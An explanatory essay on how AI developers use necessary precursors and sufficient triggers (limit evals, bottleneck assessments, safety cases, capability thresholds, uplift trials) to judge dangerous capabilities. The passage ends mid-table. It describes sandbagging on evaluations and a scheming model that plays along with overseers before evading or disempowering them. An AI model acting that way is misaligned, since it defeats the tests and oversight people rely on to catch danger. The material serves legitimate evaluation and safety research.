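# Necessary precursors and sufficient triggers as warning signs of dangerous AI

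## What a necessary sign and a sufficient sign each tell you

Warning signs of dangerous AI are observable facts about an AI system, most often abilities, that people use to judge whether the system could cause severe harm or whether a later one soon will. Companies that build the most capable AI models have written safety policies around such signs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of the practices into law. The policies rely on signs because developers train a model without designing its abilities one by one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers do not know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes do not know even after testing.

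A necessary sign is one the harm cannot occur without, so its absence is good news. A sufficient sign appears only when the danger is present, so seeing it is bad news. It is easy to draw a conclusion from one kind of sign that only the other kind supports.

In an example from AI research itself, the outcome D is that an AI automates the research without human help, picking the experiments, writing the code, running the training and judging the results. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains why people worry about something close to D. The top research teams at the time had at most a few hundred people each, and a model that could stand in for them might amount to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. Abilities relevant to weapons or hacking could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. A candidate precursor, N, is an AI that finishes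 engineering tasks that take a skilled person several days. A candidate trigger, S, is an AI that has trained a better successor on its own. Both classifications are debatable, but it helps to see first what would follow if they were correct.

### Four observations

N is necessary for D if D cannot occur without N ("if D, then N"). S is sufficient for D if S cannot occur without D ("if S, then D"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out the standard reading of such conditionals, on which "if p, then q" is false only when p holds and q does not. A single AI that ran a whole research programme but could not finish a three-day engineering task would therefore show that N is not necessary. A single AI that trained a better successor alone but could not automate research would show that S is not sufficient.

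| Observation | In the example | What follows about D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N is absent | No AI can finish multi-day engineering tasks | D is absent |
| N is present | Some AI can finish them | Nothing certain |
| S is present | An AI has trained a better successor alone | D is present |
| S is absent | No AI has done so | Nothing certain |

Inferring "D is present" from "N is present" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Turning the key may be necessary to open a locked door without force, but the door may still be bolted. Similarly, an AI could complete a week of engineering to a human-written specification and still have no idea which experiment to run next.

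Inferring that D is absent because S is absent is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. An AI might be able to train a better successor alone but not have done so, because nobody has given it the computing power or because its developer requires a person to approve each stage.

Both mistakes are partly reasonable, because N's arrival may well make D more likely, and a long period without S may make D less likely. But these claims about probability don't follow from the conditionals alone.

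While a necessary precursor is missing, AI is not yet dangerous. If finishing multi-day engineering tasks is such a precursor, an AI that finishes them could be dangerous but isn't proven to be. A sufficient trigger proves danger once it appears, but people watching for one cannot conclude that they are safe just because they haven't seen it.

### Necessary for danger means sufficient for safety

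Necessity and sufficiency can each be defined in terms of the other. N is necessary for D exactly when the absence of N is sufficient for the absence of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to the philosopher von Wright. It amounts to contraposition, since "if D, then N" and "if not N, then not D" are both false exactly when D holds without N.

This matters for how much a person takes on by calling a precursor necessary. "Multi-day engineering is necessary for automated research" sounds like a modest remark about ingredients. Its equivalent is "an AI that cannot do multi-day engineering cannot automate research, by any route", which is a guarantee of safety on one point. (Whether such a guarantee is easier to argue for than a proof of danger is a separate dispute.)

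Some philosophers doubt that the equivalence holds for ordinary uses of "if". The standard counterexample is "If you touch me, I'll scream." By the equivalence, my screaming is a necessary condition of your touching me, which seems backwards, since the scream depends on the touch. According to the Stanford entry, the problem arises because "if" can introduce either a reason why something happens or a reason for thinking that it has happened. My silence is a reason for thinking that nobody touched me, but it doesn't explain why nobody did. The equivalence still holds as a rule of inference, which is enough for warning signs because people use them to make inferences.

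But the scream also shows that a necessary condition can come after the thing it is necessary for, since "if D, then N" doesn't require N to come before D. A necessary precursor must therefore be something the dangerous outcome cannot occur without, and it must also appear first. The time between them is the lead time. Barnett and Thiergart list necessity and an adequate gap as separate assumptions that a developer would have to justify, and they think nobody can currently justify either rigorously. A precursor and a dangerous ability might emerge together, for instance if both result from some third factor. Multi-day engineering could be strictly necessary for automated research and still give no warning if the same training run produced both.

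### Conditions that suffice only in combination

Hardly anything is sufficient on its own for anything else. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) gives the example of investigators who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler in the right spot. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire. According to Mackie, the investigators mean that the short-circuit was part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together, that the other conditions in the set would not have caused the fire without it, and that no other sufficient set was present. He calls such a cause an "inus condition", which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

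His general formula is that (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for the result, where A is the factor under discussion, X is whatever must accompany it, and Y covers every other combination of factors that would produce the result. In the research example, A could be the ability to finish multi-day engineering tasks. X might then include good judgement about which experiments to run, enough computing power, and no human checkpoint that halts the work. Y might include cleverly dividing the work among thousands of copies of a weaker model, each of which works for an hour and never finishes a long task by itself.

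The formula shows how to challenge each kind of claim. A is necessary only if every combination in Y also contains it. If even one route doesn't need A, such as the swarm of weaker copies, then the absence of A is no longer reassuring. A is sufficient only if X is empty or already present in the world. Mackie notes that some causes are necessary without being sufficient. For example, nobody gets yellow fever without the yellow fever virus, but an immune person can receive the virus and stay well. People claim that a good precursor is roughly this kind of cause.

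Several precursors can also be jointly sufficient even if none is sufficient alone. If automated research required only engineering skill, research judgement, computing power and freedom from human checks, then finding all four would prove that it was possible. But a list of necessary conditions can be incomplete even if every entry is correct, and in that case finding every item on it would not prove that automated research was possible.

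The assumed background also matters. Mackie, who calls this background the causal field, observes that "What causes influenza?" has one answer if the question concerns people in general and another if it concerns people already exposed to the virus, since the virus cannot explain why some of the exposed fall ill and others do not. The causal field also addresses the objection that no condition is ever truly sufficient because a nuclear explosion might intervene, since such an explosion falls outside the field the question assumes.

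The candidate trigger also needs a stated field. Suppose engineers hand an AI a finished training recipe and double the computing power, and the AI launches the run and looks after it for a month. The AI has in some sense trained a better successor alone, but it has done very little research. S is plausibly sufficient only against a background in which the AI devised the improvement itself and could do so again. Karnofsky makes the related point that how much danger an AI adviser on biological weapons adds depends partly on facts outside the AI, such as how tightly society controls access to DNA synthesis.

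### The ability, the test and the response

So far N and S have stood for facts about the world. But abilities can't be observed directly, and people have to carry out safety policies. It therefore helps to distinguish the condition (an AI can finish multi-day engineering tasks) from the test for it (a set of such tasks with a pass mark) and from the response that a policy attaches to the result (such as delaying a release).

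The work begins with a threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and with which abilities. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Elicitation means trying to draw out the model's full ability during the test, for example with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

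Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers use precursor abilities to guard against models that do not exist yet. Evaluators work out how a future AI could cause harm, choose precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, design proxy tasks for those precursors, and try to get the current model to do the tasks. If a model shows the precursor abilities, the developer stops development or deployment until it has put sufficient precautions in place. The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar approach. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests for abilities that an AI would need in order to evade human control, including copying itself and sandbagging. Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests, is awkward to test for because it can also spoil the tests.

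Suppose a model fails a set of three-day programming tasks. Concluding that it cannot automate AI research requires assuming that the evaluators drew out its full ability, that any model capable of multi-day engineering would have passed these tasks, and that automated research requires multi-day engineering. Only the last assumption concerns whether the precursor is necessary. If the evaluators used poor prompts or the model sandbagged, the inference fails even if the precursor is necessary. The conclusion also applies only to the model they tested, not to other companies' models.

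According to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a model may also pass a test because it memorised similar tasks during training, and so appear to have an ability it lacks.

Tests for dangerous abilities also rely on necessary conditions. Most have to be much easier than the dangerous task itself, because nobody can run an experiment in which amateurs build real weapons. Karnofsky proposes that evaluators first describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, and then design simpler tests that a model would have to pass in order to pass the hard one. Failing a simpler test is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while passing means only that evaluators need a harder test. Even passing the limit eval would not strictly prove danger, since a controlled test differs from the outside world. But Karnofsky thinks developers should then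 assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, because they have no practical way left to check.

Developers can attach different duties to much the same condition, regardless of whether it is a necessary or a sufficient sign of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. At its own threshold for automated research, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that company's safety policy.

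The conditions can be hard to define. Anthropic's policy spoke of AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. One could happen without the other, for instance if researchers worked twice as fast but still had to wait for computing power. A precursor might be necessary for one and not the other, so a claim that it is necessary is unclear until the outcome is defined.

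Either a superhuman research-scientist agent or AI that causes a generational improvement in models would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that "generational improvement" has no operational definition. If that is right, OpenAI has no agreed test for when this condition has been met and its response is due.

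### What "trigger" can mean

The word "trigger" blurs these distinctions because it has two meanings. It can mean a cause of harm, as when a short-circuit triggers a fire. Automated AI research would be a trigger in this sense if it set off the runaway progress that Karnofsky describes. "Trigger" can also mean proof that the danger is already present. If an AI trains a better successor alone, the successor is evidence that the AI could already automate research. This is again the difference between a reason why and a reason for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man, Lambert, whose presence goes with good seminars either because he livens them up or because he is good at picking them. Keeping him away would ruin the seminars in the first case but have no effect on them in the second. Likewise, banning AI-trained successors might slow a feedback loop, but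 it would not remove the ability that the first successor revealed.

Finally, "trigger" can mean a sign that people have agreed in advance to act on, whether or not it causes harm or proves anything. Bengio and colleagues use the verb this way when they define risk thresholds as limits that "trigger specific risk management actions when exceeded".

Here, a "sufficient trigger" is a condition that, given a stated background, brings about the dangerous outcome or shows that the danger is present. A "response trigger" is the agreed cue for acting. One event can be both, but a developer can choose a response trigger that is far from sufficient, and often has good reason to. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends leaving a buffer by starting protective measures when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is close, before it is clearly present. For example, a rule might tighten security as soon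 as an AI finished three-day engineering tasks. This rule would use a candidate necessary precursor as a response trigger, and developers could follow it without believing that automated research had arrived.

Developers already act without proof that a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its framework. A company that "cannot rule out" an ability has lost a reason for confidence that the ability is absent, but has not shown that it is present.

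## The case for watching necessary precursors

Most new AI models are probably incapable of catastrophic harm, but their developers need a good reason to believe so. People who favour necessary precursors point out that a single missing ability can be that reason. If automating AI research takes five abilities and a model clearly lacks one of them, it can't automate AI research, however good it is at the other four.

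This also works when evaluators are unsure. Let D be the claim that a model can automate research, and suppose that the abilities N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ are each necessary for it. Then

P(D) ≤ min P(Nᵢ)

which means that D cannot be more probable than the least probable of its requirements. If evaluators see a 5% chance that a model can choose worthwhile experiments, the chance that it can automate research is at most 5%. They don't need to measure the other abilities or work out whether the abilities tend to arrive together. To show that the model *can* automate research, they would need evidence on every ability in a complete list.

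Watching for precursors should also let a company start work on safeguards earlier than if it waited for proof of danger. Karnofsky describes several safeguards that a company could not improvise once the danger had arrived. In 2024, nobody knew how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) from determined attackers takes a lot of planning.

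### From the danger down to a cheap test

Karnofsky's proposal concerns if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. X is the "tripwire capability", an ability that would itself pose a catastrophic risk if a developer released the model widely without special safeguards. As a rough bar, Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Karnofsky applies the idea of necessity in the tests for tripwires, rather than choosing tripwires because they are necessary for some further harm.

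Karnofsky's example of biological and chemical weapons shows the steps:

1. Name the tripwire. Here it is an AI that can advise a college-educated person with no deep expertise as well as a human expert could, so that this person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. Describe the experiment that would settle the matter. Determined novices would try to make and release the weapon with the AI's help, and a control group would try without it. Nobody can run this.
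3. Design the limit eval, which evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. Novices might carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the process, using a pathogen that poses similar technical problems but does not spread between people.
4. Design the cheaper prerequisite tests. Multiple-choice questions might qualify, since a model that knows little about handling pathogens can hardly coach a beginner through it.

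The argument assumes two conditionals:

has the tripwire capability → would pass the limit eval → would pass the cheap test

Contraposition reverses them:

fails the cheap test → would fail the limit eval → lacks the tripwire capability

Evaluators can get this result without running the limit eval, as long as they describe it well enough to argue about what it requires. The limit eval is useful largely because "could a model pass this laboratory exercise without knowing these facts?" is easier to discuss than "could a model meaningfully assist a terrorist without knowing them?" It also lets a sceptic say which conditional they think is wrong.

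Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent for limit evals. In that experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. For hacking, he suggests that experts typical of a middling state programme could use an AI to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to be targets.

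Karnofsky also uses AI research as an early sign of automated research in other fields, such as robotics. Developers have a strong motive to train models for AI research, its experiments give quick results, and it requires little physical work. These are reasons to expect AI research ability to come first, but they don't show that it must. An AI that was excellent at weapons research and mediocre at AI research would be surprising but possible, so poor performance at AI research is less reassuring than failure at a true prerequisite.

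The cheap tests also wear out. Karnofsky wrote that as models improved, the easy tests then in use would give neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. The limit eval is there partly as a backstop for that day. (Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

### Precursors as the thresholds themselves

A different proposal puts the precursors in the safety policy instead of the tests. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) defines "precursory capabilities" as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. In law, an act is a "but for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The paper's example is taking the contents of a vault, which a thief cannot do without opening it, however good he is at planning the escape.

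Pistillo and Stix then arrange the precursors in a "zoning taxonomy". Each precursor belongs to a zone on a gradient from basic skills to the high-impact capability, and causal links connect one precursor to the next. The gradient ends at a red line, where the risk becomes unacceptable. Someone who knows which zone a model has reached can see which abilities it still lacks and how many steps remain before the red line.

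The causal links matter because a necessary condition need not come first, as the scream example showed. But if a model can acquire one ability only by building on another, the order is fixed. We still can't tell from the zones how long each step takes, so the lead time remains unknown.

Pistillo and Stix wanted to use the zones to decide what developers should tell governments, and when. Apollo Research, where both work, says in its summary *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) that developers should report a precursor as soon as they identify it and before they deploy the model. Government AI safety institutes would receive the reports, guard them more closely the nearer the precursor is to a red line, and alert one another.

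Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, goes further and argues that developers should replace their capability thresholds with precursory capabilities. Critics had complained that the thresholds were too vague for outsiders to check. For instance, people could disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Pistillo calls the precursory capabilities "penultimate redlines" and expects them to be easier to define, test and agree on because they are smaller.

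Pistillo also wants everyone to use the same list. Developers would first seek agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Standards organisations such as NIST in the United States, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, or preferably the international body ISO, would then turn the list into a formal standard that company policies and laws could cite. They would have to agree on which capabilities are high-impact, and then on what each one requires. The second step is harder. Apollo Research has published an example, which it presents as an illustration, not a full taxonomy. It covers only scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

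When a precursor appears, Karnofsky would give a harder test to a model that has passed an easily run one. In Pistillo's proposal, the precursor can itself trigger a response, so developers tighten safeguards at each zone. This gives earlier protection, but it also burdens developers earlier, possibly for a danger that is still several steps away.

### Clearing models in stages

In practice, developers begin with the tests that need the fewest resources and move on to more demanding ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a sequence of three assessments, although developers may run them in parallel or go back and forth between them.

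A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the company released without special safeguards, it is presumably no more dangerous. The tests are mostly automatic and take days. Evaluators don't need a theory of how the harm would occur, but the assessment is of little use when a model is better than all its predecessors.

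A bottleneck assessment does need such a theory. Experts identify a step that currently stops people from causing severe harm, and evaluators test whether the model would get people past it. For novices attempting a biological attack, the bottleneck might be practical laboratory skill. If the model can't help novices with laboratory procedures, that obstacle would remain even if everyone had access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model's lack of even one bottleneck ability can be enough to show that the risk is low before any safeguards are added. When a model can overcome every bottleneck the experts have identified, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or go on to a threat simulation, which tests a large part of the attack from end to end.

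Evaluators have to decide how much ability removes a bottleneck. The Forum suggests human expertise as a natural threshold. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. The Forum acknowledges that this test assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when people approach expert performance. It adds that evaluators may apply safety margins where they must rely on expert judgement.

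A model's refusal to answer can look like inability, so some developers run tests on versions with weaker safety training. Better tools may also make the same model more capable a few months after release. The Forum therefore recommends allowing a margin for such gains or giving the result an expiry date. When the Forum wrote, assessing a model near a threshold took from a few days to a couple of weeks.

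Which step is the bottleneck depends on the attacker. Laboratory skill holds back a novice but not a trained virologist, who may need help only with design. In Mackie's terms, moving from the novice to the virologist changes the causal field. If a model is useless at the laboratory bench, evaluators could therefore be reassured about the risk from novices but learn almost nothing about the risk from experts. The Forum adds that experts asked to identify the bottleneck may get it wrong, and that an attacker might combine two models that each supply what the other lacks.

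### Drawing the requirements as a graph

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reasoning more formally. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, and according to Balesni and colleagues, developers had mainly relied on it. An inability argument sometimes needs no tests. For example, anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early text model, was built knows that it can't process audio.

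It usually does need tests, and Balesni and colleagues break the process into four steps. First, evaluators draw a graph of abilities, with arrows that show which ones depend on or influence others and never form a loop. Second, they choose tasks that measure the abilities. Third, they run the tasks and convert the results into probabilities that the model has each ability. Fourth, they combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous ability at the top of the graph. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators seldom draw the graph or write down the probabilities, but think most tests of dangerous capabilities implicitly follow this pattern.

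For automated AI research, the graph might look like this:

| Ability | What it requires | Probability that the model has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automate AI research | Multi-day engineering and research judgement | At most 0.04 |
| Multi-day engineering | Debugging unfamiliar code | 0.85 |
| Research judgement | Interpreting ambiguous results | 0.04 |
| Debugging unfamiliar code | (basic ability) | 0.95 |
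| Interpreting ambiguous results | (basic ability) | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how one weak ability limits everything that depends on it. This model is good at engineering but almost certainly can't automate research. If a later model scores 0.9 on research judgement, the limit of 0.04 no longer applies, and evaluators have to look for another missing requirement.

The limit carries over to a capability higher in the graph only if the arrows leading to it mark requirements. Balesni and colleagues also allow arrows that mark influence. For example, knowing the scientific literature may improve a model's research judgement without being necessary for it, so a model that had read little might still judge well. Anyone using the graph to argue that a model lacks a capability has to specify which arrows mark requirements.

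The argument also rests on four assumptions. The graph must include every ability through which the system could cause harm in that setting. The tests must cover all of those abilities, or failure on the existing tests must strongly predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict how the model behaves in use. And elicitation must bring out something close to the model's best performance, or evaluators must know how far below it they are. Balesni and colleagues think all four are hard to establish. The first seems to me the most demanding, because showing that a model lacks an ability needed for one route to harm doesn't rule out a route that the graph omits.

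Balesni and colleagues apply the method to scheming. They treat "scheming reasoning" as a prerequisite for all harm from scheming models. A model with this ability, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, can realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, conclude that it should play along for now, evade or disempower the overseers, or change their goals, and then carry this out. The necessity claim is nearly true by definition, since a model that can't scheme can't do harm by scheming. But the argument covers only harm from scheming. A person could still fine-tune a model that can't scheme (train it further on chosen examples) to plant flaws in critical software.

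A model without scheming reasoning also can't plan to sandbag, so evaluators can put more trust in its other test results. But they can't use this argument to validate the test for scheming reasoning, because the argument assumes the model lacks that reasoning, which is what the test is supposed to show. To validate that test, they need another method, such as fine-tuning the model on examples of excellent performance to make underperformance harder. Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models learned to do more complex tasks and to sandbag.

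### What cheap tests can offer

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks biological evaluations above theoretical argument and below uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Drug developers similarly place test-tube experiments between a theory and a clinical trial. Critics of biological evaluations say that benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, don't measure the obstacles that real attackers face, and that only uplift studies in real laboratories can show whether AI raises the risk. SecureBio answers that evaluations serve a different purpose.

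Cost is a large part of the case for watching precursors. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and a fraction of that to run on each new model. An uplift study large enough to produce a reliable result costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, while companies release models far more often. SecureBio suggests using the two together. If a study shows where the AI helped participants and where it didn't, researchers can look for benchmarks that track those differences and run them on later models.

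SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule capabilities out. If a model still clearly lacks some piece of knowledge after evaluators have made a serious effort to elicit it, they can be more confident that the model does not pose the corresponding risk. But SecureBio notes that scores usually give a lower bound on ability, because a motivated user may get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. A low score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that evaluators can estimate how much better the model might do for other users. SecureBio warns that a mistaken all-clear would be far worse than a false alarm.

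Developers can also use quick tests to spot warning signs before a model is finished. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who track leading indicators during training, such as how well a model predicts scientific text. Some give partial credit on difficult tasks so that they can see progress before a model completes one. If scores jump suddenly, developers can test the model more fully or tighten security for the rest of the training run. The Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from gains on particular benchmarks.

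### How developers word their thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest appeal to necessity. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its Critical Capability Levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause such harm. It then uses an inability argument. If a model reaches none of these levels, nor any of the lower "tracked" levels, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm.

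The individual thresholds read differently, both there and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework of April 2025:

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do | Closest description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The danger itself |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Has enough of both that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Failure to rule out danger |
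| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Substitutes for the scarce expertise that is now the primary barrier | A bottleneck removed |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | A bottleneck removed |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant | An earlier milestone |

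A threshold that describes the danger itself is trivially necessary for it but gives no warning. Google DeepMind gets its warning from separate "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Karnofsky's arrangement similarly puts the danger at the top and easier signs below it.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is closer to Pistillo's idea. OpenAI says that full self-improvement would require large investments in safety research and security, and that the company must have made significant progress on them by this earlier milestone. Anthropic has no equivalent at its threshold for automated research, but says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

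Both companies have also written about the limits of relying on a model's inability to do harm. In 2025 OpenAI said that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, but that it expected to need dependable safeguards soon. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. (The wording of OpenAI's safety rules may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a revision is under way.) Anthropic likewise allows a developer's first case against sabotage by an AI to rest heavily on what the AI can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on the AI's access, and evidence that the AI is not inclined to deceive its users.

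## The case for testing for the danger itself

Tests for precursors are most useful while models fail them. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI and biological risk, argued in 2024 that almost every test for dangerous biological abilities had this limitation. A model that failed was probably safe, but passing didn't establish whether a model was dangerous, and companies responded by moving on to a harder test. Righetti wanted researchers to ask first what result would persuade people that a model *was* dangerous, and to have a test for it ready before anyone needed one.

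### Righetti's ladder of tests

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon. The model scores as well as the top 1% of entrants in the Biology Olympiad, but critics say it is only repeating what anyone could look up. So the company turns to questions that a web search won't answer. The UK government's AI institute had written some, and Righetti reports that the best models of the time did about as well on them as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could search online. A low score would have been reassuring, but someone doing an experiment needs more than the knowledge these questions test. They also need a detailed plan that suits their own laboratory. A molecular biologist whom Righetti quotes compares this to making meringues, which seldom come out right the first time you follow someone else's recipe.

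The next test is troubleshooting, in which experts describe an experiment that went wrong and the model has to work out why. In 2024 models did much worse at this than PhD-level researchers, so the company could release its model with some confidence. If next year's model passes, a sceptic can still point out that the questions came from experts, and that an amateur may not know what to ask and may lack the practical skill to follow good advice.

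The company could then put amateurs in a real laboratory, some with an AI to mentor them and some with only the internet. Even if the AI helped them, Righetti expected credible objections. The exercise might be much easier than making a dangerous pathogen. The participants would have had a well-equipped laboratory, which most terrorists lack. And a terrorist would still have to obtain materials and plan an attack.

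Each of these tests checks for something the harm requires, but a model can pass all of them while its users still lack something else it requires. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every test then available, and decision-makers would still think the evidence too weak to justify costly measures such as locking down a model's weights or pausing development. No available test could then convince them that a model was dangerous, even if it was.

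Models quickly passed the first two kinds of test. According to UK AISI, by December 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on its open-ended biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting. Righetti, writing for the evaluation non-profit METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies had been able to rule out risks partly because models did worse than experts on such tests, but on most of the tests models no longer did worse.

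### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

A company that treats its model as dangerous may have to delay the release, spend heavily on security and refuse questions from people who have good reasons to ask about viruses. Righetti cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government especially owes people an explanation when a policy burdens them heavily, and even more so when the burden falls unevenly.

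A high score on a biology exam does badly by this standard, because a reasonable person can accept the score and still deny the danger. The danger is harder to deny if amateurs using an AI have repeatedly made a virus and amateurs working without AI have failed.

But the principle concerns the power of the state, so it applies more clearly to a law that bans a model than to a company that voluntarily delays its own. Releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could ask the company to justify that too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a better reason to collect stronger evidence than to do nothing until it arrives.

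### The gold-standard trial

Righetti's proposed "gold standard" is a large randomised controlled trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Chance would decide which half got AI mentors, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The other half could only search the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage and perhaps three months, with a large payment for anyone who succeeded. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and learn the practical skills by themselves. For safety, the researchers could choose a virus known to be defective, have an expert watch, and leave the most sensitive steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement.

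Running the test in a garage addresses the complaint about professional laboratories, and covering the work from start to finish addresses the complaint that each exercise covers only a fragment. Karnofsky's limit evals are similarly demanding, but he uses them largely to work out which less demanding tests a dangerous model would have to pass, whereas Righetti wants researchers to run something close to the hard test.

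People would also have to agree in advance on what counted as a worrying result. In an early OpenAI study, experts marked participants' written answers, and the researchers treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, a threshold they acknowledged was fairly arbitrary. Righetti concedes that the gold-standard trial has the same problem, because it is unclear whether drastic action would be justified if 5% of participants succeeded or only if 50% did.

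The Frontier Model Forum calls trials of this kind threat simulation assessments. Their main advantage over bottleneck assessments is that they don't depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, they may clear a model that can't teach that skill, even though the model helps novices work around the problem in a way the experts didn't foresee. A simulation measures how many people finish the task, whatever helped them. It can still miss a route outside the part of the attack that the researchers simulate.

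In cybersecurity, the simulation needs no human participants. Evaluators can give a model a test environment and see whether it finds new vulnerabilities and builds a complete attack on its own.

The Forum also describes how researchers might turn uplift into an estimate of risk, by combining it with the number of people who might try and their chances in the real world. As a rough formula,

extra successes ≈ A × (p₁ − p₀) × r

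where A is the number of attempts, p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and r is the chance that someone who succeeds in the trial would also succeed outside it. The trial measures only p₁ and p₀. The Forum says that there is no agreed method for the rest, and that any estimate involves a lot of judgement.

The difference between the two groups' success rates also matters. If most people in both groups succeeded, the trial would have revealed a serious danger, but restricting the AI would do little to reduce it.

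### What the laboratory trials found

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site, with Righetti's help, ran the closest approximation so far to Righetti's trial. Active Site summarises the study in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, and the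 staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI and five without it did so.

This surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

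| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
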